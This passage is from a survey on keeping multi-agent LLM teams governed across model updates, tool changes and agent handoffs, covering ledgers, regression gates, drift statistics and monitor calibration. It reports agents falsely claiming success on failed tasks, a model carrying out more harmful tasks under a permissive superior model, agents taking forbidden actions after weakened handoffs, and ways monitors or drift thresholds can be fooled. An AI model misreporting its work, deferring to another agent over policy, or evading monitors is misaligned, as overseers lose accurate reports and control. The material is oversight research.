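| Accountability | The log shows that a file went out, but not which approval the sender relied on. |
| Utility-induced | The company rewards the team for speed, and the sender stops waiting for slow reviews. |

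One remedy, Constraint State Governance, turns each rule into a signed token. The token contains the rule's identifier and version number, a test that a program can run, the rule's scope and priority, an expiry time, and a hash of the rule's text. The hash is a short value computed from the text in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same value.

A governance program combines all active tokens with the current roles, permissions, budgets, sensitivity labels and revocations. It then signs a hash of the whole collection together with the latest entry in its log. This signed hash serves as a reference to the current state of the institution. When an agent proposes a critical action, it has to submit the reference it is working from, its delegated permission, and its evidence. Suppose the sender wants to email file 18. The program makes six checks in order:

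1. **Freshness:** the sender's reference must match the current state. If the company added a rule this morning and the sender is working from last night's reference, the check fails.
2. **Delegated authority:** the sender must hold a valid permission for this task that nobody has revoked.
3. **Scope:** the permission must cover everything the action would do. Permission to email the person who made a request doesn't cover copying in someone else.
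4. **Information flow:** the labels on file 18 must allow it to leave by email, within any remaining budget for disclosures.
5. **Predicates:** the action must pass the test in every active token. The test for Rule 1 looks up whether the reviewer approved file 18.
6. **Evidence:** the sender must have supplied whatever proof the rules require, such as the approval record.

If all six checks pass, the email goes out. Otherwise the program blocks it. The program logs the decision either way, and each log entry depends on a hash of the earlier entries, so changing an entry later leaves a visible mismatch.

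Applied literally, the freshness check would cause trouble in a busy system. Every decision adds to the log and so changes the state, which makes all the other agents' references out of date. A team of three could have the harness fetch a new reference immediately before each action. With hundreds of agents acting at once, engineers would probably want separate references for the rules and the log.

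Li and colleagues state an invariant for this design: if a critical action takes effect, it passed all these checks against the current rules, and the log contains the evidence. The proof is short because the program runs an action only after it passes. The invariant relies on these assumptions:

- Nobody can forge a signature or find two sets of data with the same hash.
- Every critical action goes through the checks.
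- Each rule's test is sound, meaning that it never passes an action that breaks the rule.

Standard cryptography satisfies the first of these assumptions. Soundness is much harder to achieve, because the program has to determine an action's effects before it runs. This is easy for a command that deletes a named file, but difficult for one that runs a long script from the internet. Li and colleagues recommend isolating or escalating actions whose effects are uncertain. The invariant also covers only actions that take effect, so it doesn't help with Rule 2.

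To test part of the design, Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems. The runs involved work in healthcare, finance, law and business. A reduced version of Constraint State Governance checked each message, memory entry and final answer, and removed any information that the policy didn't allow there. These are the percentages of runs with a leak:

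| Defence | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Checks on all three | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

A company that checked only final answers would think it had almost solved the problem, even though more than two thirds of runs still leaked. The test was a replay, so the agents never had to work with the censored messages, and nobody knows how many tasks they would have completed if they had. In a second test on the same data, the strictest policy prevented all forbidden disclosures but also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information, with a leak rate of 1.7%.

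The replay covered only information flow and logging. Li and colleagues haven't tested delegated permissions or the handling of outdated rules, which are the parts of the design that matter most when agents come and go.

### Changing the agents under a fixed institution

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested more directly whether an institution's guarantees survive changes to the agents. They built a simulated mining settlement in which five agents have standing duties, such as drawing water and hauling ore. Every act the agents attempt goes to a ledger, a record that can grow but never change. The ledger program compares the act with the state of the simulated world and either accepts it into the settlement's history or refuses it. Before the experiments, the researchers named five properties that should always hold:

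- There is a single accepted history.
- The ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a machine-readable reason.
- An agent's duties can be recovered from the ledger alone.
- The ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The settlement's original agents are conventional programs with stored beliefs, not language models. The researchers interfered with them in four ways.

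In one set of runs, parts of the agents were disabled. Without the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs, the agents' belief stores grew from about 800 entries to 44,000, and the number of acts the ledger accepted in a simulated week fell from about 17 to 6.

In others, they killed the agents mid-task and restarted them 10 simulated minutes later. The agents got their duties back from the ledger and never duplicated earlier work. Their first accepted act came 20 simulated minutes after they were killed.

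They also replaced all five agents with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose only memory was the information the institution supplied. Over 12 runs, these agents claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, and no claim was false. Killing and restarting them caused no duplicate work.

Finally, the researchers gave the original agents a report of a batch of ore that didn't exist. Agents set to trust the source tried to act on it about 900 times per run, while agents set to distrust the source never tried. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts.

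All five properties held in every run, although the agents' performance varied widely. The institution still left agents to decide how to respond to a refusal. When several agents needed the same resource, the original ones tried to take it about 41 times per run after it was already reserved, because their design did not take refusals into account. The language-model agents gave up after one to three attempts. The ledger kept the history correct in both cases, but a company would still pay for the wasted attempts.

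These results come from one designed world with three runs per condition, and only one language model served as a replacement. Marsden and colleagues built the system they tested and have not yet released the software for others to check. The most important limit is that the agents were confused, interrupted or deceived, but none was trying to get around the ledger, and no capable agent had any reason to.

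### Whether the guarantees hold by construction

Although the ledger was designed to refuse invalid acts, Marsden and colleagues argue that it is still worth testing whether it does, just as it is worth testing whether a database stays consistent under load. They distinguish properties that the runs tested from those that merely held. The 5,455 futile attempts tested the ledger's refusals, and the restarts tested the recovery of duties and the protection against duplicates. But no agent ever made a false claim of completion, so the 2,581 correct claims are evidence about the language model and don't show whether the ledger would have caught a false one.

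This reply works for errors in the software, which a test under load can reveal. It is less convincing as evidence about real companies. In the simulation, an act that the ledger rejects doesn't happen, so nothing can bypass it. In a company, an agent with access to a second email account could send a file without going through the institution. To get the same guarantee by construction, the company would have to close every other route, which is most of the work.

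The objection also overlooks how much depends on which outcomes an institution enforces. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, language models share a resource. According to Marsden and colleagues, its outcomes collapse when weaker models replace the agents, and its environment enforces none of the outcomes it scores. Sustainable use of the resource therefore depends on the agents' own restraint and can end when the agents are replaced.

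An institution can sometimes preserve outcomes that it doesn't directly enforce. Marsden and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, who replaced human traders in an auction with programs that made random bids. The market still allocated goods almost as efficiently, even though no rule required efficiency. A company's own rules might bring similar benefits, but nothing guarantees them, so the company would have to test the rules with different agents.

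### What the institution can't record

An institution can act only on what reaches its records. If the document team's reviewer approves a file without reading it, the ledger still receives a valid message from an agent in the right role, and the sender is allowed to email the file. Li and colleagues accept that an instruction like "be careful with this data" can't become a precise test. They would turn a rule into a test only if the rule decides whether a critical action may go ahead, and would leave other rules to written policy and human judgement.

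A company can sometimes make hidden work visible. For instance, the institution could accept an approval only if it quotes a sentence from each annex. This would turn the original reviewer's unwritten habit of reading the annexes into a requirement for every successor. The quotes wouldn't show that a reviewer had understood the annexes, and a careless reviewer could copy the sentences without reading anything else.

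Records can also be false. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a working multi-agent system that saved memories automatically. Three false entries were plausible enough to stay in its memory until an audit found them. Cuadros and colleagues propose that a person or an explicit process should approve each entry before all the agents can rely on it, and that corrections should replace old entries without deleting them. Their system still produced a fabrication after they introduced such a procedure, and they used that error to write a new rule about when agents should abstain. They studied only one system and had no comparison group, so they can't say how much the procedure reduces errors.

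False or missing evidence is especially dangerous if the institution punishes agents. In another part of their study, Marsden and colleagues kept the agents the same and changed how the settlement judged sabotage in its mine. A program used physical marks and the agents' beliefs to decide who was responsible for each collapse. When the marks were unreadable and nobody had witnessed the sabotage, it blamed an innocent agent in 60 of 102 cases. Without access to the agents' beliefs, it left all 102 cases unexplained.

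One missing detail in the records could have a similar effect. The records normally included whether a warning sign had changed suddenly, which suggested sabotage. When the researchers removed that information, the program's false accusations rose from 4 to 44 out of 107 cases. It still reached as many verdicts as before, so a company that monitored only the number of verdicts wouldn't have noticed the problem.

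The document team's institution would also fail to detect a decline in its reviewer. If a model update made the reviewer careless, the reviewer would keep its role and permissions, and the ledger would still accept its approvals.

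## Renewing approval when the underlying model changes

The company can't rely on its records to reveal a careless reviewer, but it can retest the reviewer whenever the provider changes the model. This practice fits a strict view of guarantees, which treats a guarantee as evidence about one configuration of a system that expires when the configuration changes. On this view, a reviewer that passed its tests in spring and moved to a new model in autumn has lost its approval, even though its name and role are the same.

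The view needs a definition of "configuration". Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an agent at time t as

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

where Θ stands for the model's parameters, M for memory and context, T for tools and skills, and W for the workflow that connects the agent to others. A change in any of the four creates a new configuration. Taken literally, this would make approval impossible to keep, since an agent that saves a note after every task changes M many times a day. Engineers therefore need to know which changes matter and which evidence they affect. Researchers on self-adaptive systems, which reconfigure themselves while they run, worked on this problem before language-model agents existed.

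### Recomputing a failure probability during operation

In *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (2012), Calinescu, Ghezzi, Kwiatkowska and Mirandola proposed repeating part of the verification while the system runs. Quantitative verification calculates how probable a violation is, whereas ordinary model checking establishes whether one is possible. The calculation often uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state.

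Say the company accepts that the reviewer sometimes approves a file by mistake, but wants at most 1% of files to leak confidential material as a result. A filter in the email tool catches some of the mistakes. The chain has these moves:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reading again, after a bad scan | 0.10 |
| Reading | Correct decision | 0.88 |
| Reading | Mistaken approval | 0.02 |
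| Mistaken approval | Stopped by the filter | 0.70 |
| Mistaken approval | Leak | 0.30 |

Let x be the probability that a file the reviewer is reading eventually leaks. The reviewer may have to read it again, which brings the chain back to the same point, or may approve it by mistake, after which the filter may miss it:

x = 0.10x + 0.02 × 0.30

This gives a leak rate of x = 0.006 / 0.90, or about 0.67%, which is within the 1% limit. After a model update, the reviewer's mistake rate rises to 4% and its rate of correct decisions falls to 86%. The leak rate is now 0.012 / 0.90, or about 1.33%, so the system no longer meets the requirement. For any mistake rate m, the leak rate is 0.30m / 0.90 = m/3, which exceeds 1% once m exceeds 3%. Engineers can derive this formula before launch, so the running system only has to insert its latest estimate of m. If the leak rate is too high, the system can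 switch to a configuration that meets the requirement, such as one that sends each file to two reviewers.

It is hard to estimate m well, because someone has to recheck a sample of the reviewer's decisions and small samples give imprecise estimates. A reviewer with an unchanged mistake rate of 2% makes four or more mistakes in 100 files about 14% of the time, so four mistakes are weak evidence that the rate has doubled. The chain also contains only the moves the engineers thought of. If the new model starts quoting confidential annexes in messages to customers, no probability in the table will show it.

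### Assurance cases that change with the system

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with named evidence for each claim. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2018) built assurance cases with gaps for facts that become available only during operation. The system fills these gaps with new verification results each time it reconfigures itself. The researchers tried the method on software for an underwater vehicle and for currency trading.

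For the document team, such a case could record which evidence depends on the reviewer's model:

| Claim | Evidence | After the reviewer's model changes |
|---|---|---|
| The email tool sends only approved files | Proof about the harness | Still valid |
| Only the reviewer can record an approval | Permission settings | Still valid |
| The reviewer reads every annex | Tests of the old model | Expired |
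| A monitor notices careless reviews | Threshold set on the old model's output | Expired |

This makes the strict view more practical. A model update ends only the part of the approval that depended on the old model's behaviour, and the company can concentrate its testing on that part.

### From a new version to a release

The first precaution for language models is version pinning. An alias such as "gpt-5" points to whichever version the provider currently serves, while a pinned identifier such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" names one dated snapshot. Pinning lets the company test a new version before switching and choose when to switch.

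The tests use a regression set, a collection of saved requests for which engineers know which outcomes are acceptable. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes sorting these requests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocking the update if any category misses its threshold. In its coding assistant example, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and there must be no security violations.

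A gate like this can easily give the wrong result if the set of requests is small. A model whose true pass rate is 97% will fail a "more than 95%" gate on 100 independent requests about 18% of the time by chance. *Test Before You Deploy* leaves open how to set thresholds and how many repetitions are enough.

If the new version passes, a staged release limits the damage from anything the tests missed. The new reviewer might first work on copies of live requests without its decisions taking effect, then handle 5% of real requests, then all of them. If it does badly, the company can roll back to the old version, but only while the provider still offers it.

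*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes the strictest procedure, which is designed for banks. The system regularly checks with the provider which model version is being served. When the version changes, the system suspends the affected agent and reinstates it only after it passes a new set of tests. No exceptions are allowed for agents in the two higher-risk tiers. In the document team, suspending the reviewer would also stop the sender, because no new file could get approval. Requests would pile up until the tests were finished, so the company would need a human reviewer or a second approved model in reserve.

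There is little evidence on how well regression gates work for language models. *Test Before You Deploy* reports a manual trial with 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Code for database queries and logins stayed fairly stable between models, but structured output varied more. Some models returned empty data, and one wrapped its output in unrequested information. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper takes this as a sign of a silent update. Chance could also explain it, because a model that fails a test one time in five still passes three runs in a row about half the time.

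### Comparing two versions on the same requests

An overall pass rate can hide changes that cancel out. On 1,000 saved requests, the old and new versions of the team might each send 600 files and refuse 400 requests. But the new version might send 40 files that the old one refused to send, and refuse to send 40 that the old one sent. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic that counts such changes:

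D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's actual workload, and g is the outcome a version produces, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a human. In the example, D is 80/1,000, or 8%, although the totals are identical.

Some of the 80 changes may be corrections, so a high D doesn't mean that the new version is worse. The statistic mainly gives engineers a list of requests to inspect. It also doesn't count changes that leave the type of outcome the same. If the new reviewer approves the same files as the old one but no longer reads the annexes, D is zero.

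Random variation also complicates the comparison. A reviewer that approves a borderline file 90% of the time will give different verdicts in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs of runs. Engineers should therefore run the old version twice and compare the results before attributing any disagreement to the update. Abbas and colleagues propose the statistic as part of a conceptual framework and report no experiment with it.

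The statistic also suggests an objection to the strict view, because evidence about the old version isn't worthless. If the list of outcomes includes "breaks Rule 1", then

Pr(new version breaks the rule) ≤ Pr(old version breaks the rule) + D

since on any request where the new version breaks the rule, either the old version broke it as well or the two outcomes differ. A small D therefore carries much of the old evidence over to the new version.

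### What 3,000 clean tests buy

To show that D or the violation rate is small, engineers still have to run many tests. If a version breaks a rule with probability p on each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, the same bound of about 3/n that applies to Song's release tests. If one violation occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so engineers need about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to bound the rate at 0.1%.

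Each new model version needs its own set of test results. If each of the document team's three agents gets a new model twice a year, that makes six changes a year, and at 3,000 clean runs of the team per change, 18,000 runs. Keeping the risk of a failure over 1,000 tasks below 1% requires a failure rate of one in 100,000, and showing that rate takes about 300,000 clean tests per version.

Running 100 saved requests 30 times each also produces 3,000 results, but these show how consistently the team handles those 100 requests and are much weaker evidence about any others. The trial in *Test Before You Deploy* had at most 125 runs per model, so even if the runs had been independent and all had passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 2.4%.

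Paired comparison reduces human work more than it reduces the number of runs, because a program can compare the outcomes of the two versions and people then only have to read the requests where the outcomes differ. The company can save far more by having the harness enforce a rule, as it can with Rule 1, because that rule then needs no new tests when the model is updated.

### Why pinning doesn't settle it

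All of this assumes that the company knows when its model has changed. *Silent Updates* examined the documentation, terms and programming interfaces of nine model providers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only five document one that customers can pin. Only two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. The alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models, with ten documented releases in 19 months. One author did the scoring, and the other then checked whether the evidence supported it.

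None of the nine lets outsiders confirm that the model answering their requests is the one described in its safety evaluation, though this is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents, so a customer can record the hash during testing and request the same version later.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* cites Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Providers can also change a hidden system prompt or a safety filter. Pinning a dated identifier did not prevent the unexplained change in GPT-4o between May and June 2026.

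In the best-known early example, from 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Much of the drop came from extra formatting marks around the code. A small change in style like this can break a program that depends on the model's output. The models in that study are long out of date, but the same kind of failure can still happen.

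A company can guard against unannounced changes by running a small regression set every night, even on a pinned version. Leaving random variation aside, a set of 50 independent requests has a 99.5% chance of detecting a change that affects 10% of requests, but only about a 5% chance of detecting one that affects 0.1%.

Pinning a model also stops working when the provider retires it. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, on 14 October 2026 for users who log in through a subscription. Developers who use the programming interface would keep access, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. The Egyptian news site elbalad.news (2026) adds that OpenAI had released the model on 23 April, less than six months before the retirement date, and that Codex users would have to change any custom agents, scheduled tasks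 and scripts that named it. Both reports appeared before the retirement date, so they show what OpenAI planned, not whether it withdrew the model.

Different hosts can also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026, 143 days before the retirement date Amazon's Bedrock service had listed. Moving to another host could give a company more time, but *Silent Updates* found that hosts may add their own content filters or run a model at a different numerical precision. The move therefore also changes the configuration, and the company should test for that change.

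### When the law requires a new assessment

Some regulations already make approval expire after certain changes. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to such a system. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

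US medical-device law works similarly. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a device through a premarket notification, the manufacturer must submit a new notification before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 amendment, the FDA can also approve a plan for specified changes in advance, and changes within that plan need no new submission.

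*Silent Updates* objects that terms such as "substantial modification" rarely come with a measurable behavioural threshold. It proposes three triggers. A large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do would require full re-evaluation, measurable drift would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require disclosure within a fixed time. Its numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and a provider could tune a model to stay within them on the test requests while its behaviour drifted on other requests.

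### The old model's habits

When a company replaces a model, the new one usually takes over the old one's unfinished work, along with its history. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the new model's behaviour. The researchers gave agents series of connected tasks, such as buying six compatible products within a budget, and switched models a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They compared the new model's performance on the remaining tasks with how it performed when it had done all the earlier ones itself.

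The new models took on habits from the histories they received. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned verification in its reasoning more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. With the small model's history, it did so almost as rarely as the small model. The small model mentioned verification more often after inheriting the large one's history. Choi and colleagues counted words such as "check" and "confirm" in the reasoning, so they measured how often the models wrote about verifying something, not how often they did it.

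They express the size of such a shift as

π = (v_inherited − v_new) / (v_old − v_new)

Each v is the average measurement of some habit: v_old for the old model with its own history, v_new for the new model with its own history, and v_inherited for the new model with the old model's history. If π is 0, the new model keeps its own habit, and if π is 1, it behaves like the old model.

This is why testing a new model with an empty history isn't enough. Suppose the old reviewer double-checks 20% of files, and the new one double-checks 80% when tested with an empty history. If π is 0.9 when the new reviewer takes over the old history, it will double-check 80 + 0.9 × (20 − 80) = 26% of files, far below the 80% the company saw when it approved the reviewer.

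Task results changed along with the habits. Stronger models generally did worse with a weaker model's history, and weaker models did better with a stronger model's. The pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same successes and failures before the change, so the weaker model's extra failures alone don't seem to explain it. Most companies change models to upgrade, so they are usually moving in the direction that hurts performance.

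Choi and colleagues also tried editing the history at the changeover. These are the average percentages of remaining tasks that the new model completed, across shopping, travel planning and web search:

| History passed on | Small model to large | Large model to small |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 25.3% | 12.5% |
| Summary of each session | 29.9% | 14.7% |

Summaries helped the large model, though it still did worse than when it had done all the earlier work itself. They hurt the small model, which lost useful information or good examples. For a company that upgrades, this conflicts with the evidence on compaction, because a summary that leaves out the old model's habits may also leave out the rules. The harness should therefore summarise the old model's work but copy the rules word for word.

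A rollback has the same problem in reverse, because the old model returns to a history that the new one partly wrote. Choi and colleagues switched repeatedly between two models and got better results when they summarised only the weaker model's sessions, before passing the work to the stronger one, than when they passed on complete histories.

These results come from single runs of each condition. All the models have public weights, since major closed models such as Claude and GPT don't reveal their raw reasoning. In one exception to the results, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better on a small set of physics problems with the small model's history than with its own, perhaps because it was less likely to run out of room for its answers.

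### When a tool changes and the model doesn't

Past experience can also mislead an agent whose model stays the same. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on small calendar, task-list and mail services that changed without notice. In one case, the calendar renamed its participant field from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old version kept writing "attendees", even though the tool definition it was given listed "guests". The service accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, and the agent reported success for a meeting with no participants.

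Other changes kept a field but reversed its meaning, for example by making priority 4 the highest instead of priority 1. When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers meant, out-of-date experience was much worse than none. Agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with experience of the current version, and 23% with experience of the other version.

Experienced agents had largely stopped checking. In at most 6% of their runs, they searched the documentation before making a change. When the documentation was complete, they reported 347 of 348 failures as successes. On tasks that depended on earlier ones, the success rate of agents with out-of-date experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

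Announcing the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. Placing an instruction to read the documentation beside the request raised it to 99% when the documentation contained the answer, but agents succeeded only 25% of the time when it didn't. Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91% when the documentation contained the answer and 69% when it didn't, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

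The services were artificial, and each changed in only one detail, so the percentages don't predict failure rates in a real company. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier history themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents copied that step and succeeded 88% of the time. When agents used experience they had gained themselves, they succeeded 46% of the time. The document team's engineers should therefore run regression tests on a new model or tool with histories from the team's real work, because a tidy history written for the test can hide the failure.

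### Recalibrating the monitor

An update can also disable the monitor that should have detected its effects. Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor turns the reasoning an agent writes before each action into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The average vector from at least 500 approved runs serves as the baseline g for a high-risk agent. During operation, the monitor calculates the average p of the latest runs and measures the angle between the two:

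drift = 1 − cos(angle between g and p)

The monitor raises an alarm if the drift exceeds a threshold. Engineers set this threshold by resampling the approved runs so that normal operation triggers an alarm only 5% of the time.

With a threshold of 0.02, the monitor allows an angle of up to about 11.5 degrees. If a new model reasons just as carefully but in a different style, the angle might grow to 15 degrees, which is a drift of 0.034 and triggers a false alarm. An update can also cause a monitor to miss a real problem. For example, a monitor that flags reviews with few words like "check" would miss a new model that writes "check" in every review without checking anything. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require engineers to discard the baseline and the stored runs after every version change, then build a new baseline and recalculate the threshold.

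Their simulation shows how sensitive such thresholds are to the number of runs averaged. The baseline averaged 500 runs and the live average covered 100, so the random variation between them was proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut sets the threshold by splitting the 500 approved runs in half, which gives only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. The resulting threshold was too low, and the monitor flagged unchanged high-risk agents about 90% of the time. The simulation used artificial vectors and did not include a model update, so it supports the calibration method but does not show how much a real update would disturb the calibration.

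Recalculating the threshold on good runs controls only false alarms. To learn whether the monitor still catches careless reviews, engineers need examples of careless reviews by the new model. If the monitor catches all 59 of 59 independent examples, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of careless reviews. But a reviewer that is careless with 1% of files takes about 5,900 reviews to produce 59 examples, and someone has to find them without using the monitor. Engineers can provoke carelessness to get examples sooner, but a reviewer told to skip the annexes may write different reasoning from one that skips them unprompted.

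## Whether rules survive when one agent takes over from another

When the company replaces the document team's reviewer, the new reviewer has to learn the rules as well as pass its tests. It usually learns them from a short briefing written by the outgoing agent or by a model that summarises the work so far.

Researchers who keep the rules in the agents' own context expect a good briefing to be enough, since a capable successor can read a rule and follow it. Those who put the rules in an enforcer or an institution expect that briefings will eventually leave rules out, because the outgoing agent has to guess what its successor will need. Several experiments from 2026 test these expectations.

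### A requirement that turns into advice

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs in which the rule was known at the start. In each of 1,296 episodes, one model call read a full business request and identified an unmet requirement, such as a missing security approval. A second call wrote the handoff, and a third, given the handoff but not the company's policy, chose an action. Any failure therefore arose after the first call.

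In one example, the handoff mentioned the required approval but called its absence a formality that shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

Sun and colleagues call a requirement deactivated if the handoff omits it, postpones it, turns it into a caveat or loses the details needed to act on it. Here are some of the ways they had the handoffs written, with 72 or 120 episodes for each altered version:

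| Handoff | Requirement deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out (ownership deferral) | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summary of earlier summaries (multihop compression) | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Requirement fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
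| Summary with fixed fields for the requirement | 27.8% | 0% |

When the handoff stated the requirement exactly (first row), no agent broke it in 336 episodes, which supports trusting briefings. The other rows show how much depends on the wording. Multihop compression damaged almost every handoff but led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral, possibly because ownership deferral encourages the next agent to decide for itself, while a thin summary gives it less encouragement to go ahead.

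These rates don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the experimenters deliberately produced handoffs of each type. They also told the third agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-binding, so some of the forbidden actions came from following instructions. In the multihop condition, one model wrote the whole chain of summaries in a single response, so no series of agents took part.

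Norms that developers train into a model don't have to be passed from one agent to the next, but they can also weaken when the model works under another. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of 49 harmful tasks when asked directly and 61.2% when it was the subordinate of a more permissive model.

### A correct action can hide a damaged handoff

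Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice under each of several conditions. Without any help, agents chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of the 128 runs. When they were told to check for visible authorisation first, the rate fell to 1.6%.

The instruction had changed the agents' behaviour, but 95.3% of the handoffs still failed to state a binding requirement. Suppose the document team's sender receives a note that describes approval as a formality, but it is cautious and asks the reviewer for approval anyway. A less cautious sender that later inherits the same note may email the file without asking.

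Handoffs can also damage a rule before any agent breaks it. In another test, light summarising deactivated the requirement in 12 of 48 handoffs, yet no agent chose the forbidden action. Engineers therefore have to check the handoffs themselves as well as the agents' actions.

### Is it the new agent or the summary?

A takeover brings in a new agent and replaces the old agent's experience with a short text. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effects of these two changes using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show the correct settings for the dials.

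A life is a single play of a world, scored from 0 to 5. Each life starts from a different position, so an agent benefits from knowing the rules but not from repeating its predecessor's moves. Every world's rules can be stated in 300 characters or fewer. When Liu gave the weakest model such a statement, it reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without one.

Liu compared a single agent, which played eight lives and remembered everything, with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain could leave the next only a note of up to 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent scored about as well as the single agent had after four lives.

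To find out why, Liu ran two more versions of the chain. In one, every agent received the complete record of screens and actions from all earlier lives. In the other, agents still received 300-character notes, but the writer of each note could consult the complete record. These are the average scores of the model gpt-6.1-sol over the last four lives, in the ten worlds where it lost the most:

| What the agent had to work from | Score |
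|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note based on the complete record | 3.47 |
| The complete record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every earlier life | 4.24 |

The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59, which splits into three parts:

2.59 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent caused no measurable loss. Compressing the record once caused a loss of 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one caused a further loss of 1.82 points, or 70% of the total. That share was 82% for gpt-6-astra but only 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, partly because gpt-5.6-terra also wrote poorer notes from the complete record.

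The 70% figure is probably a little too high. Liu chose the ten worlds because the ordinary chain had done badly in them, and some of those bad results would have been bad luck that new runs wouldn't repeat. Across all 56 worlds, notes based on the complete record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61%.

Liu's explanation is that an agent can pass on only what it has understood. Some rules become clear only when an agent compares several lives. Each agent in the ordinary chain sees only one life and doesn't know which of its puzzling observations will matter later, so it leaves them out. This fits the finding that gpt-6.1-sol lost almost nothing in worlds it could solve within two lives.

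Better instructions for writing the notes didn't raise the score. When Liu asked gpt-6.1-sol to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, the score was 1.57, slightly below the 1.65 for an ordinary note. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because the notes then had room for raw observations.

### Rules that someone gave the agents

Liu's agents had to pass on knowledge they had worked out themselves, whereas the company told the document team about Rule 1. A rule like that fits in one sentence and takes no experience to understand, so a chain of agents should pass it on more easily.

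Even so, Liu's notes sometimes dropped facts they had already stated. When gpt-6.1-sol had a fact right in one note, it also had it right in the next 89% of the time. If a company rule survived each handoff with that probability, independently of the other handoffs, it would survive seven handoffs only 0.89^7 = 44% of the time. Liu's agents recovered 14% of missing facts in the next note, but a sender that was never told about Rule 1 is unlikely to discover it by handling files.

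A study of financial governance by Li and Wang, cited in *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also provides some evidence on rules given to agents. The rate at which policy facts were weakened or lost rose from 0% when one agent did all the work to 85% when a coordinating agent briefed others. That figure comes from a model with 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

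### Whether turnover removes bad habits

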